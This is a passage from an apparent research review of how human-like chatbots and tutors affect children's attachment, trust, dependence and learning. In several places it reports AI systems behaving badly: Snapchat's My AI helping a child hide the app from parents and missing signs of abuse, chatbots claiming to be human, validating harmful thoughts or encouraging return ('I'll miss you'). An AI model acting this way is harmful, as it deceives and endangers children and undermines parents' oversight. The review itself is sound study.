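These effects look far larger than anything in the Google experiment, but the designs exaggerate the contrast. Kadambi and colleagues had each person try nine versions in a row, so a cold reply stood out against the warm one before it, whereas each person in the Google experiment saw only one wording. The instructions for warmth also changed tone, content and expressiveness together, so we can't tell which sentences made the difference. People gave ratings after every two exchanges, which is enough to form an impression but not a relationship.

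### Telling children what a robot lacks

The closest evidence from children concerns robots. A group at the University of Amsterdam ran a series of experiments with the robot Nao to test whether telling children what the robot is changes how they relate to it. In *Transparency about a Robot’s Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), a researcher told the children. In *The wizard and I* (2022) and *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot told them. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) instead compared a robot that revealed personal things about itself with one that gave only facts, and also varied whether the robot asked the child questions.

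| Experiment | Children | Change tested | Closeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Straten and colleagues, 2020 | 144, aged 8–9 | Researcher explains what the robot lacks | No clear change | Lower |
| *The wizard and I* | 168, aged 7–10 | Robot gives facts about itself | No change found | No change found |
| van Straten and colleagues, 2022 | 293, aged 7–10 | Robot makes personal disclosures instead of giving facts | No change found | No change reported |
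| The same experiment | The same children | Robot asks the child questions | No change found | Higher |
| *Transparent robots* | 276, aged 8–10 | Robot states that it is a machine and lacks human capacities | Lower | Lower |

In the 2020 experiment, each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, which chatted, told a story, danced and played a guessing game. The researcher interrupted 14 times. For example, after Nao asked for a child's favourite colour, the researcher explained that robots have no favourite things because machines don't like or dislike anything. Children in the comparison group heard equally long remarks on other subjects, such as how many colours there are. Nao said the same things to both groups.

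The explanations greatly changed what children believed. On a five-point scale, agreement that Nao could think for itself, choose what to do, have feelings and know it was a robot fell from 3.53 to 1.60. Some of that drop may only show that children remembered what an adult had just told them. But agreement also fell, from 3.53 to 2.22, on a second set of questions that were less similar to the script. Even so, on a scale from human (1) to machine (9), the children who had heard the explanations placed Nao at only 6 on average.

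Trust fell from 4.33 to 3.89, so it remained high. Children were asked whether Nao was honest and trustworthy and could keep a secret, which measures trust in a confidant rather than belief in its answers. The reason for the drop is less clear. The researcher described Nao's limits and also demonstrated them, by getting the child to give an answer that Nao couldn't handle and by turning the robot to face the wrong way while it carried on talking. Children may have trusted it less because they had seen it fail. Van Straten and colleagues suggest another possibility, that children felt Nao had been hiding something.

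Closeness, measured by statements such as "Nao is a friend", fell from 3.89 to 3.75, which could easily be chance. Van Straten and colleagues conclude that children's feelings of friendship don't depend on how they perceive the robot, and note that children of this age also feel close to animals and television characters. The study is too small to support that conclusion. By the formula above, 72 children per group give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.47 standard deviations, three times the gap that the Google reanalysis could detect. The true fall in closeness could be almost 0.4 points, nearly as large as the fall in trust.

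The 2023 experiment supports the more cautious reading. It had almost twice as many children, and both closeness and trust fell. The larger sample may explain the difference, or the information may have worked differently coming from the robot. In 2020 the group had chosen not to let Nao describe its own limits, reasoning that this would imply that it knew itself. But when the robot did describe itself, children became less attached to it. A self-description can therefore reduce attachment or encourage it, depending on its content, and a rule against all self-descriptions would also remove those that reduce it.

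*Transparent robots* also reports that children's beliefs about the robot's human qualities statistically accounted for at least part of the fall in closeness and trust. This comes closer than the earlier trust experiments to tracing the whole path from wording to belief to trust. The link between belief and trust is still a correlation, because the researchers assigned children to hear the information but couldn't assign what they believed.

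In *The wizard and I*, however, factual statements by the robot made children see it as less like themselves but did not change how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it. The study had a smaller sample, which had to cover two manipulations. In the other manipulation, some children saw that a person was controlling the robot. These children thought the robot was less autonomous and less human-like, but the study found no difference in how close they felt to it.

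For a tutor, the most useful result may be that children trusted Nao more when it asked them about themselves, apparently because this made it seem better at understanding what they think. An earlier review by the same group (van Straten and colleagues, 2019) also linked closeness and trust to a robot's responsiveness. Nao's personal disclosures did not make children feel closer to it, and made them less likely to think it could understand their feelings. A tutor can ask children about themselves without describing itself, just as most of ELIZA's replies contained no self-description.

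Older users may respond differently to disclosures. Van Straten and colleagues cite a study in which high-school students felt closer to a robot, and trusted it more, when it gradually revealed worry, embarrassment and loneliness than when it gave only facts. They also cite a study in which people felt more intimate with a chatbot that disclosed things about itself over three conversations. So a sentence such as "I get lonely too" may have little effect on an eight-year-old and much more on a 15-year-old, although no experiment has compared the two ages.

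None of these children used a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Nao's lines were scripted and an assistant controlled it, so the researcher could truthfully tell children that it could say only what someone had put into its computer. That explanation would be wrong for a current chatbot tutor, which can respond to almost anything a child types. Children would also have more reason to doubt an adult who told them that the tutor couldn't really talk to them. A robot's face and body could also make any of these effects stronger or weaker than they would be with a text chatbot.

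### Why the youngest adults are a poor guide to children

In the 2026 reanalysis, adults aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less human-like than older generations did, with scores about 1.1 points out of 25 below the average. They also rated it as less trustworthy and its answers as less accurate. These results from adults do not show that a ten-year-old would be more sceptical still.

The scores for human-likeness did not follow a steady trend with age that could be extended to children. People aged 27 to 42 scored above average, those aged 43 to 57 scored close to average, and those aged 58 to 77 scored above it again. Generation fitted the scores slightly better than exact age did, which suggests that experience with technology may matter more than age itself. Cohn and colleagues suggest that the youngest adults knew more about AI's errors and biases. A six-year-old has not had that experience,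 and in research on children, by contrast, younger children generally attribute more human qualities to machines than older ones do.

The youngest adults' low scores also don't show how they respond to the wording, because a group can see little humanity in a system and still be swayed by a voice or an "I". Cohn and colleagues found no sign that the effects of either cue differed between generations. But with only about 175 of the youngest adults per pronoun, the researchers could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.3 standard deviations within that group, twice the threshold for the whole sample.

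Many other studies of trust in AI have also relied on adults. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how design affects trust in AI, and 28 of them reported participants aged 18 or over. Of the 33, 24 measured trust only by self-report. A version of the Google experiment for children would need to give pupils of different ages the same tutor with and without "I", make some of its answers wrong, and record which answers the pupils accept instead of relying only on self-report.

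## How open-ended chat leads to disclosure, attachment and dependence

Unlike the adults in the Google experiment on pronouns, a child at home chooses the subject and can keep chatting all evening. Children of the Digital Age gives an invented but ordinary example in which a pupil finishes a maths exercise with a chatbot, asks it why a friend has stopped speaking to them, and ends up discussing how it feels to be excluded. A content filter would have no reason to block any of those messages.

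Critics of open-ended chat often worry more about a cycle that repeats over weeks than about any one reply. The chatbot asks a question and validates the child's answer. The child discloses something personal, and the reply seems understanding. The product stores what the child said, which makes the next conversation more personal, and the child returns. A chatbot tutor could keep this cycle going whether or not it describes itself in human-like terms, as these invented lines show.

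| Step | With self-descriptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and validating | "Oh no, I'm so sorry. I'd love to hear what happened." | "That sounds horrible. What happened?" |
| Seeming to understand | "I know exactly how that feels." | "Being left out by a best friend really hurts." |
| Remembering | "I've been thinking about you and Maya all day." | "Yesterday Maya wasn't speaking to you. Has anything changed?" |
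| Bringing the child back | "I'll miss you. Promise you'll come back?" | "This chat is open day and night." |

### Which steps need a human-like speaker

A chatbot can ask questions and validate the answers without claiming anything about itself. Children in the Amsterdam experiments trusted the robot Nao more when it asked them about themselves. A chatbot can also ask questions that don't follow naturally from the user's request. In an example DeepMind researchers gave in 2021, a user asks what to make for dinner, and the chatbot replies that it depends on their mood and asks, "How are you feeling?"

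Young people may even confide in a machine because it isn't a person. Radesky and colleagues note that adolescents tell chatbots things they fear a human would judge them for. In a 2022 study, Abbasi and colleagues found that children revealed more about their mental health to the robot Nao than to a human interviewer, and concluded that the children felt they wouldn't get into trouble for it. People may not need to trust a chatbot much to confide in it. In a 2025 survey of British 18-to-24-year-olds by the research organisation Autonomy, half were comfortable discussing their mental health with a confidential AI companion, but only a quarter trusted their own companion "completely" or "quite a bit".

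Self-descriptions probably matter more when the chatbot responds to what the child has disclosed. Radesky and colleagues argue that lines such as "I understand you" and "I can tell you're sad" exploit teenagers' drive to attach to their peers and belong. In *Do AI Companions Understand?*, McStay and Bakir (2026) surveyed 1,009 British 13- to 18-year-olds who used AI companions, and most said that companions do understand. Some may have meant only that the chatbot follows what they type. ELIZA gave people a similar impression by rephrasing their own sentences. Agreement can also make users feel understood. For example, a girl who complains that her classmates are against her may feel understood by any reply that takes her side.

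A chatbot needs only stored notes to remember a user. The adults who tested the companion Lita noticed that it recalled facts about them, but not that it had failed to learn their habits. A few recalled facts may therefore be enough to make a child feel known. None of the experiments described below compared a chatbot that remembers with one that forgets, so they can't show how much memory adds to attachment.

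A child may return to a chatbot simply because it is always available and keeps responding, but human-like self-presentation can also make her feel responsible for it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Replika, a companion chatbot, in which emotional dependence often involved seeing the chatbot as having needs that the user must look after. A child who attributes feelings to a chatbot in this way may go back for its sake as well as her own, and messages such as "I'll miss you" encourage her to.

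Disclosure, attachment and dependence can also develop with a chatbot that isn't sold as a companion. *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation* (McStay, 2026) argues that British teenagers overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools* (Carrigan, 2026) proposes a pipeline from practical use to conversation, then companionship, then dependence. This pipeline is a hypothesis, and it does not establish how many people who start with practical use go further.

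Some companion chatbots make much stronger claims about themselves than any tutor is likely to. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, records what several chatbots replied in November 2026 when asked whether they were human. A Character.ai character answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to feel pain and joy. Users may take such answers as part of the fiction and still be attached to the character. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2025) argues that people may know they are talking to code and still have the same experience. It quotes a Reddit user who wrote of an AI companion, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

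### Sympathy without understanding

The education researcher Nomisha Kurian uses the term "empathy gap" for the mismatch between how well a language model imitates empathy and how poorly it may understand a child's situation. Because the model relies on patterns in text, its reply can sound caring but be wrong if the child's situation is unusual or the danger lies in something the child has not said.

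In 2023, adults posing as teenagers tested My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. When one said their parents wanted to delete the app, the chatbot encouraged an honest conversation with them, then explained how to move the app to a device the parents wouldn't know about. When testers posing as a 13-year-old described a relationship with a 31-year-old, it offered romantic advice and missed the signs of abuse. Its friendly follow-up questions also drew out more personal details. Snapchat strengthened its safeguards after these tests, but a review later that year still found replies unsuitable for young users.

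Kurian also discusses a 2021 case in which Amazon's Alexa, asked for a challenge, suggested that a 10-year-old girl touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. Alexa did not run on a large language model at the time and had taken the idea from the web. The case shows that a system can process a request correctly and still fail to detect that its answer is dangerous for a child. It is poor evidence for an empathy gap, because the answer expressed no sympathy.

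A better model might recognise more of the warning signs that My AI missed. That would make disclosure safer, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce dependence, because a child has more reason to return to a chatbot that responds well to their troubles.

### Five risks in one framework

In May 2026, Radesky and colleagues published a framework in *JAMA Pediatrics*, named DOSAD after the five risks it covers, for the risks of "social AI", meaning products that use language models and mimic human social behaviour. The definition is broad enough to include a search chatbot that begins its answer with "Sure thing!"

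| Risk | How it arises | What Radesky and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Data harvesting and privacy | Teenagers reveal worries that companies could use to target advertising | Limits on data collection and targeting |
| Overtrust | Children who feel attached to a product are likelier to follow its advice, even when it is dangerous | Rigorous safety testing, and designs that help users think for themselves |
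| Sexual interactions | Role play can have effects like those of grooming, and can adapt to the child | No sexual or sensual content for minors |
| Attachment and manipulation | Human-like talk appeals to the need for connection, and a company can then charge for access | Rapport only where it serves a goal such as tutoring |
| Dependence through compulsive use | The product is always available and supportive, and uses features such as notifications and leaderboards | Fewer features that promote engagement, and support that builds skills |

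The framework separates attachment from compulsive use, which people often confuse. A teenager could open a chatbot forty times a day without feeling anything for it, as many do with short-video apps. Removing the chatbot's claims to care would do little to change that habit, whereas removing notifications might. Another teenager could feel deeply attached to a chatbot she uses for ten minutes a week.

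Radesky and colleagues say that their framework is preliminary and that research is limited. Some of their evidence comes from adults. For example, they expect lonely teenagers to be drawn to these products partly because of a study by Fang and colleagues, in which participants were about 40 on average. They also argue that teenagers who avoid vulnerable moments with other people will lose practice at handling them. That is plausible, but a shy teenager might instead use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation and then have it.

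### Which style adolescents prefer

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how adolescents respond to a chatbot that talks like a friend. They recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. The adolescents and parents all read two transcripts, each under 200 words, in random order. In both, a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

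In one transcript, the relational chatbot told the student that it cared, was proud of them and was "always here to listen". In the other, the transparent chatbot said that AI doesn't experience feelings and talked about what many students go through. Both encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group. Participants then chose which chatbot they preferred.

| Preference | Adolescents | Parents |
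|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Parents were twice as likely as adolescents to prefer the transparent style, but more than half of parents still preferred the relational one. These figures exclude anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Twenty-seven adolescents, nearly a tenth of the sample, wanted neither.

The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

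| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Liking | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. If so, a developer could drop the relational style without making the chatbot less helpful. But the gap in helpfulness (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which they treat as real. Their tests adjusted for different characteristics of the adolescents, which may be why only the smaller gap was statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that adolescents probably found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful too.

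The experiment also can't show which part of the relational style mattered. The chatbots differed in their use of "I", their praise, their promises of support and their reminders about being an AI. The student's lines differed too. In the relational transcript, the student says the day was "awful" and that being ignored made them feel unimportant, and thanks the chatbot for listening. In the transparent transcript, the student says the day "wasn't good". Readers may have rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer partly because they saw the student open up to it more.

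To find out who preferred which style, Kim and colleagues used questionnaires with an average score of about 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Parents reported on family relationships and friendships, and adolescents reported their own stress and anxiety.

| Measure | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
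| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Those who preferred the relational style also had poorer friendships than those who liked both styles equally, but not clearly poorer than those who preferred the transparent style. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly across the groups. The pattern fits Epley and colleagues' prediction about people who lack company.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style can especially appeal to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, but their figures support a weaker claim. Two-thirds of the adolescents who made a choice preferred the relational style, and their average anxiety score of 51.3 is close to normal. Only about 35 preferred the transparent style, and they were the unusual group, with markedly low anxiety. Their scores may be better evidence of which adolescents are content with an impersonal chatbot than of which are at risk from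 a warm one.

Participants in the study gave their first impressions of someone else's conversation and did not chat with either chatbot themselves. Kim and colleagues cite another study that comes closer to testing attachment. In that study, people who used a relational chatbot for a week felt a stronger bond with their chatbot than people who used a less relational one.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

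Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a longer study in which they asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode and topic. The mode was text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, which was more expressive and emotionally responsive. The topic was anything the person liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set non-personal topic (such as how history had shaped technology).

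The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive or otherwise problematic use, and emotional dependence, which included distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling that they needed it. The table shows the results for loneliness and dependence, adjusted for participants' starting levels. The first three comparisons also adjust for time spent chatting.

| Comparison | Did the researchers assign it? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
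|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| More time per day | No | Higher | Higher |

People who used the voices did slightly better than those who used text, which suggests that sounding human is not enough to make people dependent. The largest difference in dependence was only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the advantages faded among people who used the chatbot most. With heavy use, the neutral voice was linked to less time with other people and more problematic use than text was.

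Differences in usage time and wording complicate the comparison between voice and text. People given a voice chose to talk for longer, at 5.6 minutes a day for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging one, compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time therefore leaves out any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking. The text chatbot sounded least like a person, but automated classifiers found empathy in 47% of its replies, compared with 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. Participants also disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking.

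People assigned to discuss personal matters became slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything, which complicates the idea that disclosure breeds dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were linked to greater dependence than free choice. But reflecting on gratitude because a study requires it is very different from confiding in a chatbot after a bad day, so disclosure could still lead to dependence when people choose to confide. Free choice of subject also led people to talk longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 5 in the other two groups, which is one of the few causal results on open-ended chat itself.

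Heavy users ended up lonelier and more dependent. This is the most often quoted finding and the hardest to interpret, because the researchers didn't decide how long each person chatted beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't rule out the second explanation, because someone's life could have got worse during the study, for example if their marriage broke down in the second week. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but there was no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

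People who saw the chatbot as a friend, trusted it more or thought it shared their emotions tended to be more dependent on it at the end of the four weeks. The researchers asked about these perceptions only then, so dependence may have shaped them rather than the other way round.

Most participants were never close to serious dependence. After a week they averaged 1.45 on the 1-to-5 scale, and over the whole study they chatted for little more than the required five minutes a day. The study could easily miss a severe effect on one person in a thousand. It also can't show how a lonely 13-year-old would respond to a chatbot she had found for herself.

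### Problems that build up over a conversation

Regulators have begun to examine how conversations with chatbots develop, as well as individual harmful messages. *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) brings together Ofcom's research on AI companions, a discussion paper and an account of what the use of companions could mean for online safety. In a survey of chatbot use published the same day, Ofcom found that both children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship. According to Children of the Digital Age, the discussion paper considers how a chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance, so the risk may come from how an interaction develops.

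A child might ask a chatbot to settle every quarrel with her friends. Even if each reply is sensible, she could stop talking to her friends about the quarrels. Ofcom's survey recorded what people reported doing, so it can't show how often this happens or whether it harms anyone.

There is some evidence that chatbots' replies get worse as conversations go on. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. Its researchers held 180 conversations of up to ten prompts with ten AI systems, on themes of antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They rated about one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots as high-risk. Mainstream chatbots became more likely to give a potentially harmful reply as a conversation continued, usually by reinforcing a conspiracy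 theory rather than encouraging violence. Among the mainstream systems, dedicated companions did worse than general assistants.

Researchers wrote the prompts, so the tests don't show what children encounter. But the tests suggest that agreement can build up even over a conversation that isn't about the user's or the chatbot's feelings.

### What families and states allege in court

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) attributes regulators' unusually rapid response to a series of high-profile tragedies involving companion chatbots. Some of the families have sued. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed the app's characters to seem like real people, including a romantic partner and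 a therapist, and that her son had become dependent on them.

Character Technologies argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. Google said that it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a case. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The settlement ended the dispute without a finding that the chatbot caused the boy's death.

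In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Their allegations closely match the disclosure loop. They say that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to confide in it, and received replies that validated his most harmful thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had separately acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

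Cases like these can't show which feature of a chatbot causes the harm. Kim and colleagues describe the published transcripts as human-like, intimate and highly affirming, and note that in some the chatbot agrees with the user's negative thoughts. Because these features appear together, the transcripts can't show whether a chatbot that agreed just as readily but never claimed to care would have been safer. Lawsuits also concern the worst outcomes, so they don't show how common those outcomes are.

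The attorneys general of eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also claim that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Because the states' case concerns what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT, a court could decide much of it without determining whether human-like wording makes children attached.

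## What learners gain and lose from a conversational tutor

The best argument for a human-like tutor is that children may learn more from it. Few families can pay for a private tutor, and a program that only prints corrections is a poor substitute. If a pupil tries harder to follow an explanation when it seems to come from a person, a chatbot that never says "I" might teach her less, even if it is safer.

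### Why conversational wording might help

The psychologist Richard Mayer and his colleagues developed this argument into social agency theory. In *Principles of Multimedia Learning Based on Social Cues*, Mayer (2012) proposes that social cues in a lesson can prime a social response. Learners who feel that someone is talking to them try to make sense of what is said, as they would in a conversation, and this effort helps them apply the material to new problems. They don't have to believe the lesson has a mind, and their response could be as mindless as the politeness that Nass and Moon saw people show to computers.

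Mayer's personalisation principle, which follows from the theory, holds that people learn more deeply from conversational wording than from formal wording. In a narrated animation about the lungs, for example, "the nose" becomes "your nose". Mayer reports that learners given conversational wording did better in all 10 tests, with a median advantage of 1.3 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a random learner from the conversational group would outscore a random learner from the formal group about 82% of the time.

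A broader set of studies suggests more modest effects. *Designing instructional text in a conversational style* (Ginns, Martin and Marsh, 2013) combined experiments on retention (remembering what a lesson said), transfer (using it on a new problem) and learners' impressions.

| Outcome | Average advantage of conversational style, in standard deviations | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.54 | Yes |
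| Retention | 0.30 | Yes |
| Effective mental processing | 0.62 | Yes |
| Friendliness | 0.46 | Yes |
| Feeling helped to learn | 0.16 | No |
| Interest | 0.15 | No |

An advantage of 0.54 means that a learner with the conversational version would do better than one without it about 65% of the time. That is still a good result for changing a few words, but it may not last. In studies longer than 35 minutes, the effects on learning were small and no longer significant, and a school might use a tutor all year. The Australian Catholic University's guide *Spoken language* also notes some sign of publication bias, which would inflate the averages, and says the review didn't assess the quality of individual studies. Mayer's experiments mostly tested university students, so the size of the effect in a nine-year-old is uncertain.

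The averages also cover several kinds of rewriting. Ginns and colleagues included studies that switched between the third person and the first or second, spoke directly to the learner, used politer phrasing, or made the author's views and personality more visible. Only some of these changes involve a speaker who says "I". Making the author more visible is also hard to do with a chatbot, because it has no personal memories of school to share.

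In a rival explanation, the speaker hardly matters. Almeida (2024), in *More personal but not better*, cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues as further support for the personalisation effect, and links the effect to self-reference, the tendency to learn information better when it relates to oneself. On this account, "your nose" helps because it relates the material to the learner, so a tutor could keep the whole benefit by saying "you" and never "I". If social agency theory is right, "I" might add something, but these averages can't show whether it does because they don't separate the two pronouns.

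### Stories and cartoons that respond to children

The most useful experiments with young children come from the education researcher Ying Xu and colleagues, who tested conversation during stories and television programmes.

*Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022) describes an experiment in which 117 children aged 3 to 6 heard a picture book about three bears who break their mother's seashell. An adult read it to some children, and a Google smart speaker read it to the others. In both groups, some children only listened, while others also answered nine questions, such as what the bears had broken, and got feedback on their answers.

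Two further experiments used *Elinor Wonders Why*, an American science cartoon. *Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022) compared the broadcast version of one episode with a version in which Elinor, the main character, asked questions and responded to the child's answers. *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children’s Science Learning from Television Shows* (Xu, He and colleagues) used two other episodes and added a third version, in which Elinor asked the same questions, waited for a fixed time and gave a generic reply whatever the child said.

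| Children | Comparison | Difference in test scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 117, aged 3–6 | Story with questions and feedback, against story alone | +0.51 |
| The same children | Smart speaker, against adult | −0.14 (not significant) |
| 77, aged 4–6 | Responsive Elinor, against broadcast version | +0.33 |
| 246, aged about 4–7 | Responsive Elinor, against broadcast version | +0.32 |
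| The same children | Generic Elinor, against broadcast version | +0.17 |
| The same children | Responsive Elinor, against generic Elinor | +0.16 |

The largest experiment suggests that about half the benefit came from being asked questions and half from getting a relevant response. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because the difference between responsive and generic replies was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included four children with very low scores whom they had originally excluded. Children did become more likely to answer the responsive Elinor as the episode went on, but not the generic one.

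Elinor did this without a large language model. Software turned each spoken answer into text, sorted it into one of several categories and played a matching reply. In one episode, Elinor asked how she and her friends had made their cardboard car go faster. If a child didn't know, she listed three things they had tried (a new colour, a cupholder and a streamlined shape) and asked which had worked. If the child was still wrong, she explained the answer. An 11-minute episode had only about ten such exchanges.

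The smart speaker result is easy to overstate. By the formula used earlier for the Google experiment, the smallest gap that groups of about 58 children can reliably reveal is around half a standard deviation, or somewhat less after adjusting for age and vocabulary. The adult also had to follow the speaker's script, and replied briefly, without elaborating, when a child asked a question or started a conversation. So the experiment shows that a smart speaker can roughly match an adult whose responses are restricted in this way.

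Even so, the children spoke differently to the two partners. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, studied 90 children, apparently from the same group. On questions that required inference or summary, the children's answers averaged 7.8 words with the adult and 5.8 with the speaker. They also used a wider vocabulary with the adult, but spoke more clearly to the speaker. Their accuracy was about the same with both. A child who understands the story equally well with the speaker may still get less practice putting ideas into words.

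Other researchers have found similar results. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, whose average age was nearly six, and found that a chatbot's support was comparable to a person's. A 2026 conference poster, *Examining Children’s Scientific Misconceptions from an Educational Video*, compared four versions of the Elinor episode on why snakes shed their skin. Among 124 children aged 4 to 7, those who talked with the AI character showed fewer misconceptions than any other group, including those who talked with a person. Each version had only about 30 children, so the advantage over a person needs to be replicated.

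Fondness for Elinor probably does not explain why children learned more when they talked with her, though the evidence is limited. In the experiment with 77 children, those who talked with her scored 2.82 out of 4 for attachment and those who only watched scored 2.81. The two groups differed mainly in their belief that she could hear and understand them. The attachment score was based on two questions, such as whether the child wanted to make friends with Elinor, after a single episode. Still, the result shows that a character can teach better by responding to children without them becoming noticeably more attached to it.

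None of the experiments removed human-like cues, however. Before the story, both the adult and the smart speaker asked for the child's favourite colour and then claimed to share it. When a child stayed silent, the responsive Elinor might say, "I'm really curious about what you think." The generic Elinor didn't, so claiming to be curious could account for some of the difference between them. Asking "What do you think?" might have worked just as well, but nobody compared the two. Elinor is also a cartoon character with friends and adventures in every version. The Overdeck Family Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Enhanced Interactive STEM Media* describes a trial by Xu with about 200 children at home, but it also compares interactive episodes with broadcast ones, so it can't show whether Elinor's personality matters.

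### Hints, answers and who does the work

The clearest danger of tutors that run on large language models is that they do the work the pupil was supposed to learn from. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised without AI, some with ordinary GPT-4, and some with a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of solutions. All the students then took an exam without help.

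| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with hints | 127% higher | No detectable loss |

Both AI groups chatted with the same model, so a human-like style is unlikely to explain the difference between them. What the model gave away is a much better explanation, although the hints also drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems. Students who received hints more than doubled their practice scores but did not do clearly better in the exam than students who had no AI. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have badly misjudged what both AI groups had learned.

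Ordinary chatbots don't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who'd had access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and a week later they were still 0.21 ahead. They also enjoyed the work 11% more.

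The students in this experiment most often asked the chatbot to explain concepts. They knew a test was coming and that their payment depended on how well they did, so they had a reason to learn the material rather than just finish the essay. That may be why the result differs from the Turkish one, though the students were also older and the subject was different. Contractor and Reyes found that the few who had AI do the work for them submitted better essays at first but lost that advantage when they wrote without it a week later. This fits the Turkish trial, but the evidence is weak because students chose how to use the chatbot and only 9% of users, probably fewer than ten people, fell into this group.

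Other studies show that better work doesn't always mean more learning. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) cites an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which writers with AI improved their essays more than others did, but gained no more knowledge and spent less effort planning and evaluating their work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance in maths and reading, but left them less persistent and less successful when they worked without it. The paper's own analysis covers millions of answers on a commercial maths platform. It compares problems that are easier and harder to hand to a chatbot, and supervised with unsupervised work, and concludes that generative AI reduced study time and learning. The students weren't assigned to use AI, so this conclusion holds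 only if nothing else explains the pattern.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of American science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. According to the paper, researchers know little about whether a tutor restricted to hints changes its approach when a student stays stuck. A pupil who hasn't understood three hints may need a worked example or a teacher's help.

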